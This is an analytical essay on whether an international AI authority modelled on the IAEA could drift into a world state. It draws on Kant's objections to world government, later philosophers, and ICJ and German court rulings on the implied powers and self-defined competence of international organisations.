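# Would an international AI authority with a narrow mandate become a world state?

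## The proposed authority, the world state and how to tell them apart

An international artificial intelligence (AI) authority is a proposed organisation that governments would set up to monitor, and perhaps restrict, the most capable AI. A common model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The idea became widely known in spring 2023, when three cofounders of OpenAI proposed an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the proposals that followed. Supporters usually want the authority to have one job, but some critics doubt that it would keep to that job and fear that it would become a world state. A world state is a single authority with final, enforceable say over all peoples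 on an open-ended range of matters.

Governments took up the argument at the United Nations in autumn 2026. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" for AI (President of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The next day, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China backed the leaders' call, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree by the following year on a framework backed by independent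 oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

People who call an international AI authority a "globalist scheme" may fear different things. Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, which criticizes one such plan, warns that a president or king could silence critics by citing the agency as an outside authority on misinformation. That would be a serious abuse, but the national ruler would hold the power and the agency would only supply the justification. In a world state, national governments would no longer hold power, so the danger of this abuse is separate from the question of whether an AI authority would become one.

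### Organisations, mandates and the thing to be controlled

An international organisation is a body that states create and run together for a shared purpose. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, uses the term broadly to cover formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization, small secretariats that serve a treaty, and loose groups such as the G7. An AI authority with any power to bind its members would almost certainly be a formal organisation. Its founding treaty would set out its mandate, the tasks and powers that states give it. An organisation with a mandate for one task, such as nuclear inspection, is a function-limited body.

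States keep most of these organisations weak on purpose because, as Chesterman (2021) explains in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, stricter international laws would attract fewer adherents and stronger institutions fewer members. Governments make the decisions themselves and leave the administration to a secretariat. On this view, a weak AI authority is the normal outcome, and anyone who predicts a strong one has to show why. However, the literature review lists as an open question what rules should govern changes to an AI body's mandate as the technology develops, and the answer could upset this expectation.

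Many of the plans focus on compute, the computing power from specialised chips that developers need to train and run AI. Because chips are physical, a body that wants to control AI can track them more easily than ideas. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out that the chip supply chain and the cloud computing industry are concentrated in a few countries, and that oversight of data centres could reveal large training runs.

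Proposals usually target frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available, so a treaty that names "frontier models" covers different systems every year.

AI is also a general-purpose technology that people use across the whole economy and government, as they use electricity. Most ministries, hospitals and banks can work without ever handling uranium, so a body that controls it has no obvious power over them. A body that controls advanced AI might have such power, which is the main reason to doubt that the nuclear comparison settles the question.

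### Four kinds of AI body

Researchers have mostly sorted the proposals by purpose; *International AI Institutions* lists seven models. Sorting them by what a body could do to a state or firm that disagrees with it is more useful here, and gives four kinds.

The mildest kind of authority advises and sets standards. The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, appears to be of this kind too. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records further signatures two weeks later. RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet states,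 lists the organization's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Governments can ignore advice, but standards are harder to ignore once trading partners insist on them.

A second kind of authority inspects and verifies. Ho and colleagues describe several ways to do this, which vary in how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In a more intrusive version, an organisation checks whether countries have adopted the right rules and sometimes whether they enforce them, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does. In the most intrusive, inspectors would look for large data centres and go inside them. Such a body would learn a great deal about its members, and Ho and colleagues expect some states to stay out for fear of losing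 secrets to rivals. But it would only gather information, and someone else would have to act on it.

The third kind decides who may build what, either by licensing or by prohibition. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for an international regime to enforce a worldwide prohibition on superintelligent AI. A ban leaves officials less discretion than licensing does, because they have fairly little to decide once states have agreed on a definition. A licensing office makes a new decision with every application and can attach conditions, which makes it easy to introduce new aims. The weak point of a ban is its definition, because officials who may revise what counts as superintelligent have most of a licensing office's discretion.

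The fourth kind builds and holds AI jointly. Chesterman recounts a precedent from 1946, when the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a body with exclusive control over atomic power, from the ownership of raw materials to the running of power plants. The Soviet Union refused. Ho and colleagues sketch a much milder version for AI, a partnership between governments and companies that would acquire or develop advanced systems and spread their benefits. It could also use those systems to repair security holes in critical infrastructure, counter disinformation campaigns and check whether others obey AI rules. These are reasonable aims, but a body that pursued all of them would be working inside the networks and public debates of many countries, with tools that its members might be unable to match.

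The risk of drift can therefore differ from one AI authority to another, and an argument that succeeds against a joint laboratory may fail against a scientific panel. Real proposals also mix the kinds. The institution in the September call would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds, which puts it somewhere between the first kind and the second. The Carnegie Endowment paper predicts several overlapping bodies, none with authority over the others. Dividing the work this way would keep each mandate narrow, but it would do less to restrain a strong licensing body if the other bodies could only give advice.

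### Six tests for a world state

The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant hoped for lasting peace between states but warned against merging them under one ruler. He argued that a world government's laws would lose force as its territory grew, and that it would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy.

The six tests below draw on Kant, the sociologist Max Weber and constitutional law, but the combination is this report's own.

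1. Range of subjects. Can the body act on one matter only, or on whatever it takes up? Lawyers separate states from organisations at this point: a state has general authority, while an organisation has the powers that its members gave it.
2. Final say over its own powers. When a member objects that the body has overstepped, who decides? German constitutional lawyers have a word for this power, *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the competence to determine one's own competence, and they treat it as a mark of sovereignty.
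3. Means of coercion. Weber defined the state in 1919 as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical force within a territory. An AI authority is unlikely to have soldiers, so the test also counts the power to withhold something that people need.
4. Direct power over firms and persons. Can the body give orders to a company or a citizen, or must it go through governments? Alexander Hamilton, defending the draft United States Constitution in 1787, blamed the failure of the earlier American confederation on the fact that it could legislate only for states and never for individuals.
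5. No practical exit. Can a state leave, or decline to join, at a price it can bear? Kant himself contrasted a congress of states, which its members may dissolve, with a union like the American one, which they may not.
6. No outside check. Does any power beyond the body's own institutions remain that could stop it? This is the core of Kant's fear, since a government of the whole earth has no neighbours.

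For the sixth test, courts and elections under the body's own constitution do not count as outside checks, because a well-run world state would have them too. The tests show whether something is a world state, not whether it would also be a tyranny, though Kant claims that a world state leads to tyranny.

The government of Japan is near one end of the scale, and the Universal Postal Union, which has set the rules for mail between countries since 1874, is near the other.

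| Test | Government of Japan | Universal Postal Union |
|---|---|---|
| Range of subjects | Anything parliament takes up | Mail between countries |
| Final say over its own powers | Parliament and voters can amend the constitution | Member states write and amend the rules |
| Means of coercion | Police and prisons | None of its own |
| Direct power over firms and persons | Taxes, licenses and arrests them | Works through governments and postal operators |
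| No practical exit | No region has a legal right to leave | Any member may leave at a year's notice |
| No outside check | Other states remain | Member states remain |

Japan meets five of the six, and misses the last only because other countries exist. The postal union meets almost none, although nearly every country belongs to it, so worldwide membership alone is weak evidence of a world state. Its members can also leave. The United States gave notice in 2018 and withdrew the notice a year later, after the members changed the postal rates it had objected to.

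The second test deserves more weight than the others, so the tests should not simply be added up. A body that decides its own limits can widen its range of subjects without anyone's permission, and it is then better placed to seek the other powers. The UN Security Council scores high on coercion because it can impose economic sanctions and authorise military force, which Chesterman considers unusual among international organisations. But it is still far from a world state, because its remit covers only threats to international peace and security and its member states tightly control its powers.

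An AI authority could coerce countries by restricting trade in AI or access to it, which people watching for an army could easily miss. Ho and colleagues suggest that states might refuse to import AI from countries the authority has not certified, much as they bar flights from countries without ICAO certification from their airspace. They also suggest giving access to AI technology or computing resources only to countries that take part. Losing that access could hurt a country whose hospitals and tax office run on AI more than many trade sanctions would. This dependence would also complicate the fifth test, because a country that cannot do without the supply cannot really leave.

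If a body has the final say in practice and can enforce its decisions, it is a de facto world state, whatever its treaty provides. The tests therefore have to cover both its formal powers and its behaviour.

### Three routes of drift

Drift here means movement towards meeting more of the six tests. It can happen by law, when states amend the founding treaty, accept a court's broad reading of it or add new treaties. It can also happen by practice, when staff and members get used to the organisation doing more than it did before.

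The IAEA offers a small example of each. Chesterman notes that setting safety standards was at first an incidental role for the agency. The standards were not binding, but states came to rely on them when writing their own nuclear laws, which is growth by practice. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, states concluded additional treaties that turned some of this guidance into binding rules, which is growth by law. The agency's expanded work stayed within nuclear energy and had the consent of governments, so its results on the first two tests barely changed. Such growth is common and does not by itself show that an organisation is becoming a state.

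On the last route, the mandate is neither changed nor stretched, but the thing it controls becomes more important. Suppose that in 1880 governments had founded a bureau to license large electric generators. Its decisions would have concerned a few lighting companies. By 1950 the same treaty would have let the bureau's officials decide which cities had power. Uranium never became that important, because nuclear power did not fulfill the hopes of the 1950s for electricity "too cheap to meter." AI may already be following the same course as electricity. Ho and colleagues remarked in 2023 that AI, unlike nuclear materials, was used by billions of people every day, and that it would be hard to decide which systems an international body should leave alone.

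Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1 million in four years. An authority with a mandate to prevent some dangerous ability would then have to watch far more people, including small firms and universities, and its work would become more intrusive every year. An authority whose mandate covered only training runs above a fixed cost would lose control of that ability. The wording of the mandate could therefore decide whether the authority gains or loses power over society, even if its officials never seek more.

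The kind of body matters most on this last route. As AI becomes more important, a scientific panel would gain readers and a licensing office would gain applicants who badly need a licence, but a joint laboratory would own the AI itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a single country or coalition that became much more powerful than the rest of the world combined could turn into the de facto world government. A group of states that built the most capable AI together and kept it from everyone else could be such a coalition.

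## Philosophical argument: does Kant's objection reach a body with one task?

Kant warned against a government that would rule everyone on every subject. An AI authority would have one task, so his warning counts against it only if what he feared could also arise in a body with a narrow mandate. He explained this fear in three works between 1793 and 1797, and the explanations differ in ways that affect whether the warning applies to an AI authority.

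### What Kant wrote

In his 1793 essay known as "Theory and Practice," Kant argued that constant war would eventually push states into a common constitution, just as violence between individuals had pushed them into states. But he added that such a universal peace might be more dangerous to freedom than war, because it could lead to "the most fearful despotism," as he thought had already happened more than once in states that grew too large. If peace did pose that danger, states should instead form a federation under an agreed law of nations, without a single head. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, notes that the wording is conditional. Kant thought a world state ran a greater risk of despotism than other states and that the result would be worse, but not that a world state had to be despotic.

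In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant says that, according to reason, states can leave a condition of war only by giving up their lawless freedom, accepting binding public laws and forming a growing state of peoples that eventually includes everyone. He calls this a world republic. Because states refuse to form one, he settles for a "negative surrogate," a lasting federation that prevents war but has no power to compel its members. Later he says he prefers a world of separate states, even though they may fight, to one in which a single power outgrows the others and becomes a "universal monarchy," because laws lose their force as a government's borders expand.

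The most practical version of Kant's objection is in section 61 of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Kant writes that a state of peoples covering too much territory would be impossible to govern and could not protect its members, while several such bodies would go to war with one another. He concludes that perpetual peace is out of reach, but that states have a duty to keep moving towards it. To do so, he recommends a congress that states join voluntarily and can dissolve at any time. His model was an assembly at The Hague earlier in the century, where even the smallest republics brought complaints about the hostilities of others.

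Kant also used "despotism" in a special sense, to mean a government in which the same ruler makes the laws and carries them out, and so treats the public will as a private one. He thought that a monarchy could avoid this and that the ancient democracies had not. A government can be despotic in this sense without being cruel or having a wide range of responsibilities. If an AI office wrote its own licensing rules, applied them and judged the complaints, it would be despotic within its field. This suggests that having one task may not be much of a defence.

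### Size, absorption and the missing rival

Kant packs several reasons into a few sentences, and someone who refutes one of them has not refuted the rest.

Kant's claim about size is the easiest to attack. Critics say that he generalised from his own century, and Fang agrees that new technology could solve the problem of administering a very large state. AI might do so more thoroughly than the telegraph did. But Kant also relied on an informed public to restrain rulers, which is why he called freedom of speech the sole safeguard of the people's rights. Fang argues that political decisions in a world state would be so abstract and distant that most people would stop paying attention, and that better communications would not make them care.

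Fang supports this with a review that found less political participation in larger communities. The review was about municipalities, so it is weak evidence about the whole world. Still, few citizens follow the work of technical agencies even now, and people are unlikely to protest over how much compute a developer may use without a licence. A body with one technical task might attract less participation than a world parliament, which would at least hold elections.

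Kleingeld (2004), in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, thinks Kant's real objection was to absorption, in which one power takes over the rest. When individuals force one another into a state, they create law where there was none, and Kant considers even a bad state an improvement. But states already have internal law, so a strong state that forces a weaker one into a union may destroy rights that the weaker state's citizens had secured. It also takes the decision away from those citizens, which is wrong even if the union's laws are better. A federation that peoples join freely has neither fault, and on Kleingeld's reading it remained Kant's ideal. According to Fang, Arthur Ripstein similarly reads the passage on soulless despotism as a rejection of colonialism.

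Fang objects that how a state began does not settle how it governs. Kant conceded that civil society usually began with violence, but he thought states could still reform themselves. The 1795 text supports Fang, because Kant's stated reason is that laws weaken as a government's range grows, and they would weaken just as much in a union that everyone had voted for. But Kant never gave up the world republic as an ideal, which would be odd if he thought every world government equally dangerous. *Institutionalising Kant's Political Philosophy* still lists this old dispute among the debates about his work. If Kleingeld is right, it matters whether states joined an AI authority freely. If Fang is right, it matters whether anyone can restrain the authority afterwards, which free consent does not guarantee.

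In the eighteenth century, "universal monarchy" had a broader meaning than one state absorbing the others. Fang cites the historian Franz Bosbach, who found that it meant a supreme power in Europe, not necessarily a monarch, that claimed the right to intervene in the affairs of all states by regulation and coercion. An AI authority would not absorb any state, since each would keep its territory, but a strong global regulator is closer to Bosbach's description than to a conquering empire.

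The part of Kant's objection that matters most here is that a world state would have no rival. Kant thought competition kept rulers tolerable because a ruler needs wealth to hold his own against his neighbours, and the commerce that produces wealth requires some freedom. In a 1786 essay that Fang quotes, he even said that the danger of war was the only thing still moderating despotism. A world state, having no neighbours, would lack this reason for restraint. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant contrasts the peace of a "graveyard of freedom," which comes from sapping everyone's energies, with a peace that rests on lively competition.

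People in a world state would also have nowhere to flee. Kant does not say so in that passage, but his rule of hospitality suggests it. He writes that a state may turn a stranger away only if it can do so without causing his death, and this rule can help a fugitive only if there is a second state.

### The argument that a narrow body escapes

Someone who wants an AI authority and also takes Kant seriously can argue as follows.

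1. Kant objected to a state, in which a superior makes the laws and everyone else must obey them.
2. A function-limited body has authority over one subject, because its treaty gives it no other.
3. Its members keep everything else, including their armies, courts and taxes.
4. While they keep these things, they remain separate peoples who can stop the body if it oversteps, and their citizens can still move from one country to another.
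5. Kant's objection therefore does not apply to the body.

Several later writers would accept most of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) quotes a minimum definition of world government by Richard Falk, a scholar of international law. Falk's definition requires compulsory settlement of all disputes, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature that can enforce its laws, and some central leadership. Even a strict AI licensing office would meet only a small part of that definition.

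In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls followed Kant in predicting that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife. But by world government he meant a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally have. He accepted cooperative associations among peoples, and thought a body like an ideal United Nations might condemn unjust institutions inside a country, impose economic sanctions and, in grave cases, intervene by force. If Rawls is right, a limited body can have a lot of coercive power without becoming what Kant feared.

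But Kleingeld points out that the reasons Rawls borrowed from Kant count only against a universal monarchy, so he has no argument against a federation that peoples join freely. She also doubts that his middle position is stable, because if the association of peoples can enforce its decisions in disputes between members, it starts to look like a federation, and if it can't, the disputes may go unsettled.

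The critical theorist Iris Marion Young went further than Rawls in dividing authority by task. She proposed global regulators, each with its own field, such as the environment, trade and finance, or communications and transportation. They would have authority over companies and individuals as well as states, and she believed this was compatible with local and cultural autonomy. An AI regulator would fit easily into her list.

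Kant's own recommendation also seems to favour the narrow body. His federation had a single purpose, to end war, and he says it should seek no power of the kind states have. But it was also voluntary, easy to leave and unable to coerce anyone, and Kant never says whether he would have approved of a narrow body with the power to coerce.

The argument depends mainly on its fourth premise, that the members can still stop the body. The treaty's text shows what it assigns to the body and what it leaves to the members, but this premise is an empirical claim that could turn out false even if the treaty doesn't change.

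### Power over something everyone needs

The opposing argument starts from the premises that Kant feared unchecked power and that the number of issues a body's mandate covers is a poor guide to its power.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Albert Einstein proposed a world government in 1946 that would settle conflicts between nations and have sole control of offensive weapons. Weapons are only one subject, but whoever holds all the offensive weapons can also impose its will on taxes or religion, so Einstein was right to call the body a government. Alexander Wendt, who studies international relations, similarly defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He says that such a state could leave culture, the economy and local politics alone. On his definition, a world state could have a fairly narrow job.

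A body can also gain general power by controlling something people need. Suppose one man owns the only well in a desert town. He deals only in water, but he can ask for votes, land or silence in return. Kant saw a similar danger in credit. He wanted to stop states from borrowing for foreign affairs because a state with enough credit could build up a war chest larger than the wealth of all other states combined, and he thought money might be the most reliable tool of war.

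An authority that decided who may have advanced AI could set conditions on any subject in exchange for access. Its power would then be general, even though its mandate mentioned only AI.

This is a good argument, but dependence alone is not enough. The owner of the well rules the town only if the town has no other well or stored water, he can refuse one family while supplying the next, and the townspeople cannot take the well from him. A country that has already copied a model onto its own computers has its own supply, at least until the model becomes outdated. A country with an authority's data centre on its soil could seize the building. Nearly everyone once needed the mail, but the Universal Postal Union could not use that need to rule anyone, because its members owned the post offices and carried the letters.

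So AI's importance does not by itself make its regulator a government. The argument succeeds against an authority that controls the supply, can discriminate between customers, and has nothing to fear from them.

This would be a problem even if the authority never misused its position. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree when someone has arbitrary power to interfere in their lives, even if that person is kind and leaves them alone. On this view, the townspeople are unfree if the owner can cut them off at will. Good intentions among an AI authority's staff would not answer the objection, but rules that the staff cannot change and that someone else enforces might.

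### Where Kant's successors draw the line

Most philosophers who have taken up the problem since Kant reject the choice between fully sovereign states and a single world government, but they disagree about where to put the limit.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas eventually proposed limiting a world organisation's powers by subject matter. In 1995 he wanted to turn the UN into a cosmopolitan democracy with stronger powers of coercion. Kleingeld recounts that he later gave this up because he thought the world's people would never share the collective identity that a world state needs. In *The Divided West* (2004), he gave the world organisation only two tasks, keeping the peace and protecting human rights, and left large regional powers to negotiate about energy, the environment and finance. AI fits this scheme badly because the same training run could produce a system that falls under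 both arrangements. The world organisation would have to prevent its use to make a biological weapon, while the regional powers would negotiate how banks may use it.

Otfried Höffe, another German philosopher, relies on a rule instead of a list. His essay "A Subsidiary and Federal World Republic" appears in a collection edited by Babić and Bojanić. Subsidiarity means that a higher level of government acts only where the lower levels cannot do the job. If a dangerous AI model can harm people everywhere no matter who trains it, no state can manage the risk alone, so under this rule the task should move up. A national ministry can decide whether a hospital may use a model to read X-rays, so that task should stay with the ministry. The rule would be a real obstacle to an authority that drifted from regulating training into regulating everyday use, if someone other than the authority applied it.

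Thomas Pogge would divide ultimate authority, giving states the last word in some areas and world bodies with real means of enforcement the last word in others. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks this cannot work, because someone has to decide which level a question belongs to, and whoever can enforce that decision is sovereign. A nuclear agency would seldom face this problem, since few policy questions involve uranium, but an AI authority would face it constantly. A rule on automated hiring, for example, could be labour law or AI law. States might give such disputes to a separate court that decides nothing else, which would keep the authority from ruling on its own limits. Tännsjö could fairly ask what happens when a powerful member ignores the court.

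Kleingeld suggests that global bodies should gain reach or powers only through fully democratic processes. This rule would cover an amendment to an AI treaty. It would do little about officials who gradually get used to doing more, and nothing if the mandate stayed the same while AI became more important, because there would be no decision to vote on. Kant offers a partial remedy in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, where he says that an alliance of states must be one that members can renounce at any time, and so must be renewed from time to time. If an AI treaty expired every ten years, governments would have to look again at what the authority had become.

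Getting consent also takes time. Kleingeld notes that Kant at one point expected the progress towards a state of states to take "thousands of years." People who fear superintelligence think in years, so they may be tempted to let the leading AI powers set up an authority first and obtain everyone else's agreement later, which Kant forbids on Kleingeld's reading.

Pettit has a strict idea of freedom but is fairly relaxed about international agencies. He says the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund could dominate people, but considers powerful states the greater threat. Cécile Laborde, who works in the same tradition, thinks he separates the two too sharply, because powerful states use international institutions to entrench their own position. The legal scholar B. S. Chimni goes further, claiming that the world's economic institutions already form a "nascent global state" that serves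 powerful countries and transnational capital.

Chimni uses "state" more loosely than the six tests allow, since these institutions have separate mandates and governments can withdraw from them. But he describes a real possibility. If the same few governments controlled an AI standards body, an inspectorate and a licensing office, giving each a narrow mandate would not help much.

### Applying the strands to the four kinds of AI body

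The parts of Kant's objection apply very unevenly to the four kinds of authority. The table lists Fang's point about public attention as a separate part because better technology would not resolve it.

| Strand | Advises and sets standards | Inspects | Licenses or bans | Builds jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws weaken with distance | Hardly, since it enforces little | Somewhat, if sites multiply | Yes, it must enforce its rules everywhere | Hardly, since it works at a few sites |
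| The public stops paying attention | Yes, with little at stake | Yes | Yes, with much at stake | Yes, especially if the work is secret |
| One power absorbs the rest | No | No | If strong states force others to join | If its members outgrow everyone else |
| No rival and no refuge | No | Only if others punish on its word | Yes for licensing, much less for a ban | Yes, unless others can build their own |

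Inspectors can have power over a state before they find anything, because a state that knows they are coming may change its behaviour. Pettit counts "invigilation," or watching someone, among the ways of dominating them. But Kant's objection would apply to inspectors only if other states had agreed in advance to cut off any country the inspectors reported, because a report would then automatically bring punishment.

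A worldwide ban on superintelligent AI is not despotic just because it leaves people who want to build it with nowhere to go. A worldwide ban on the slave trade does the same to slave traders, and few people would call that a loss of freedom. A ban on superintelligent AI also gives the authority no supply of AI to hand out or withhold. The danger is the search powers that enforcement may require.

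A licensing office can favour one applicant over another, and a company that it treats unfairly cannot escape it by moving abroad. It could also make the world more uniform. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American political theorist Michael Walzer argues that people pursue their different values best when there are many avenues and many agents. If licences came with conditions on what models may tell their users, one office's view of acceptable speech would apply almost everywhere. Walzer's objection would be much weaker against an office that licensed only on the basis of specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

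The joint laboratory comes closest to Kant's universal monarchy, at least if a few states own it and prevent everyone else from building a rival. Kleingeld discusses Thomas Carson's 1988 proposal that the great powers or the nuclear powers agree on a world state and then compel other countries to join. She replies that the people of those countries would lose their political autonomy. A laboratory whose founders offered access only to countries that accepted their rules would be a milder version of the same plan. If every country could join with a fair share of the votes, Kleingeld's objection would largely disappear, but Fang's would remain because the laboratory would still have no rival.

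An authority that succeeded could also weaken a protection for people's freedom. Kant thought rulers left their subjects some freedom because states were rivals, and the authority's supporters want it to stop states from racing to build dangerous AI. Ending the race would remove little of this protection if AI were one industry among many. It would remove much more if AI became the main source of wealth and military strength, because states would have stopped competing where it mattered most.

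However, Kant's mechanism works only if rulers need free and educated people to produce wealth. If AI ever produced most wealth without them, competition between states would no longer give rulers a reason to keep people free and educated, even in a world with no AI authority. This weakens the case against the authority, because critics cannot assume that, without it, rivalry between states would protect freedom as Kant described.

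### Checks and exit

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the members of an AI authority could still stop it or leave it. Members might stop it by overruling its officials, refusing to fund it, or ignoring an order without being punished. To leave, they would need another source of chips and models.

The purpose of an AI authority makes it harder to rely on a voluntary league like Kant's. In 1800 the writer Friedrich Gentz complained that states would honour such a league only as long as peace would have lasted without it. Kant's own example does not help his case, because the understanding reached at The Hague broke down and, he wrote, the right of nations then survived only in books. Kleingeld replies to Gentz that a voluntary league can still prevent some wars and shorten others, and that sceptics notice only its failures.

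Her answer is less convincing for AI. A league does enormous good even if it fails to prevent one war in ten, but an AI authority may have failed if it misses even one catastrophic system. Founders who believe this will want to make leaving difficult and keep objecting members from blocking the authority's decisions. They may have good reasons, but they would be removing the safeguards that separate a function-limited body from the government Kant feared. Whether states have kept the power to stop or leave the organisations they depend on is a question for law and history.

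## Legal evidence: how far an organisation may go beyond its treaty

For a century, courts have had to decide what an international organisation may do when its treaty does not cover the matter, and they have used two doctrines with opposing effects. The doctrine of implied powers gives an organisation the powers its tasks require, even if they are not in the treaty. The principle of speciality limits it to the tasks that states gave it.

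*Notes on the Attributed Powers of International Organizations* (Gadkowski 2024) traces the principle of speciality to a 1927 opinion about the European Commission of the Danube, which managed shipping on the lower river. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the world court of the interwar years, held that the commission was not a state and had only the functions its statute gave it, but could exercise them "to their full extent" unless the statute restricted it. Speciality therefore limits the purposes an organisation may pursue, but implied powers give it further means of pursuing them. If an AI authority's treaty defined its purpose broadly enough, that purpose could justify almost any power.

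### How judges widened the UN's powers

In September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to its staff. The UN Charter did not mention such claims. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the judges reasoned roughly as follows.

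1. The members gave the UN large tasks, which it could not carry out unless it could hold rights and duties under international law.
2. It could not work effectively if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together whenever it had a claim.
3. It has to send people to dangerous places, and they can be independent only if they rely on the UN for protection and not on their own governments.
4. An organisation has the powers that come to it "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties."
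5. The UN can therefore claim on behalf of its injured staff as well as for its own losses.

All the judges agreed about the UN's own losses, but four of the fifteen dissented on the claim for the victims. One of them, the American judge Green Hackworth, wrote that the UN had only delegated and enumerated powers. He would have allowed implied powers only where the organisation needed them to use a power that the treaty expressly granted. If a treaty gave an AI agency the duty to prevent disasters and the power to inspect data centres, Hackworth's test would let the agency do whatever inspection required, such as bringing measuring equipment into a country. The majority's test might give the agency far more power, by letting it do whatever preventing disasters required.

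The ICJ also held that fifty states, representing the vast majority of the international community, could create a body whose legal personality even non-members had to recognise. An AI authority with similar support could probably bring claims against a country that never joined, but this would not necessarily allow it to give that country orders. The court added that the UN was not a state, and still less "a super-State," a term it did not define.

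The next major dispute arose when some members refused to pay for the forces that the General Assembly had sent to Egypt after the Suez crisis of 1956 and that the UN had sent to the Congo in 1960. They argued, in part, that only the Security Council could act on matters of peace and security. The ICJ held by nine votes to five, in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), that the costs were expenses of the UN. It pointed out that the Charter gives the Council "primary", not exclusive, responsibility for peace. Only the Council may order coercion, but the force in Egypt was there with Egypt's consent.

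The ICJ also said that if an action seems appropriate for one of the UN's stated purposes, the presumption is that the UN had the power to take it. This reasoning would help any organisation accused of overreach. The judges described the UN's purposes as broad but not unlimited. A member that objects still has to overcome the presumption, and that is harder when the purposes are broader.

The opinion was only advisory, and France and the Soviet Union kept refusing to pay for the Congo operation. The United States tried to have the Soviet Union's vote in the General Assembly suspended over its arrears, but gave up in 1965. The UN had won the legal argument, but powerful members could still refuse to fund its operations.

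### Why health did not cover nuclear weapons

In 1993 the member governments of the World Health Organization (WHO) voted to ask the ICJ whether using nuclear weapons in war would be illegal, given the effects on health and the environment. No health service could cope with even one nuclear explosion, so prevention was the only useful response, and the governments reasonably thought it required clarity about the law. But a UN agency may ask the court only about legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities.

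In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the ICJ refused, by eleven votes to three, to answer the WHO's question about whether using nuclear weapons would be legal. The judges accepted that the WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare for them. But those effects would be the same whether or not the use was legal, so the WHO did not need the answer to do its work. The judges found that none of the 22 functions in the WHO's constitution was sufficiently connected to the question.

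The judges then considered the principle of speciality. The UN's founders had planned a system in which the UN had a general scope and separate agencies covered particular fields. Arms control belonged to the UN itself. If an agency could rule on weapons whenever they affected its objectives, the term "specialised agency" would mean little. The ICJ also rejected the argument that a proper majority vote had settled the matter, because following the right procedure does not give an organisation a power it lacks.

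The International Court of Justice answered much the same question for the General Assembly on the day it refused the World Health Organization's request. The court was willing to consider the legality of nuclear weapons, but it held that the question fell outside the health agency's remit.

Gadkowski reports that commentators generally see the 1996 opinion as a departure from the earlier cases, and that some call it the end of an era of broad readings. He adds that the judges did not reject implied powers in general. In his view, an organisation with only its written powers would be practically unable to function, because treaty drafters cannot foresee everything the organisation will have to do.

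The opinion would limit an AI authority less than it limited the WHO. The WHO could treat burns without knowing whether the bomb was legal, but an authority trying to stop a dangerous training run would need to know who had the chips, so the connection to the organisation's work that was missing in 1996 would often be present. The argument about the division of work also relied on the UN Charter's rules for specialised agencies, and governments might set up an AI authority through a separate treaty outside that system.

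### Who decides where the limits are

German rulings on the European Union give the fullest treatment of *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the power to decide one's own powers. Grimm (2009), in *Defending sovereign statehood against transforming the union into a state*, explains that under these rulings the member states, not the Union, decide which powers to transfer to the Union.

Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, explained in its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* why the country may not give this power away. The European Union's authority comes from its member states, which remain "masters of the Treaties." Voters can hold their parliament responsible for a transfer of power only if parliament knows what it is transferring, so it may not transfer unspecified powers. Germany must also be able to take back the powers it transfers and to leave the Union.

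The judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that a treaty cannot fix everything in advance and that institutions tend to read their own powers generously, citing the 1949 opinion on the UN as an example. They worried about the combination of vague powers, institutions able to extend those powers, and no outside scrutiny of how those institutions interpret the treaties. They thought this would lead, step by step, to *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the power to decide the extent of one's own powers. The court therefore kept the right to declare an EU act inapplicable in Germany if the EU clearly exceeds its powers.

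Global organisations have weaker arrangements for deciding the limits of their powers. In 1962 the ICJ recalled that the drafters of the UN Charter had considered giving the court final authority to interpret the Charter, but had not done so. The judges concluded that "each organ must, in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction." Often nobody reviews the organ's decision, so it stands unless enough members resist it.

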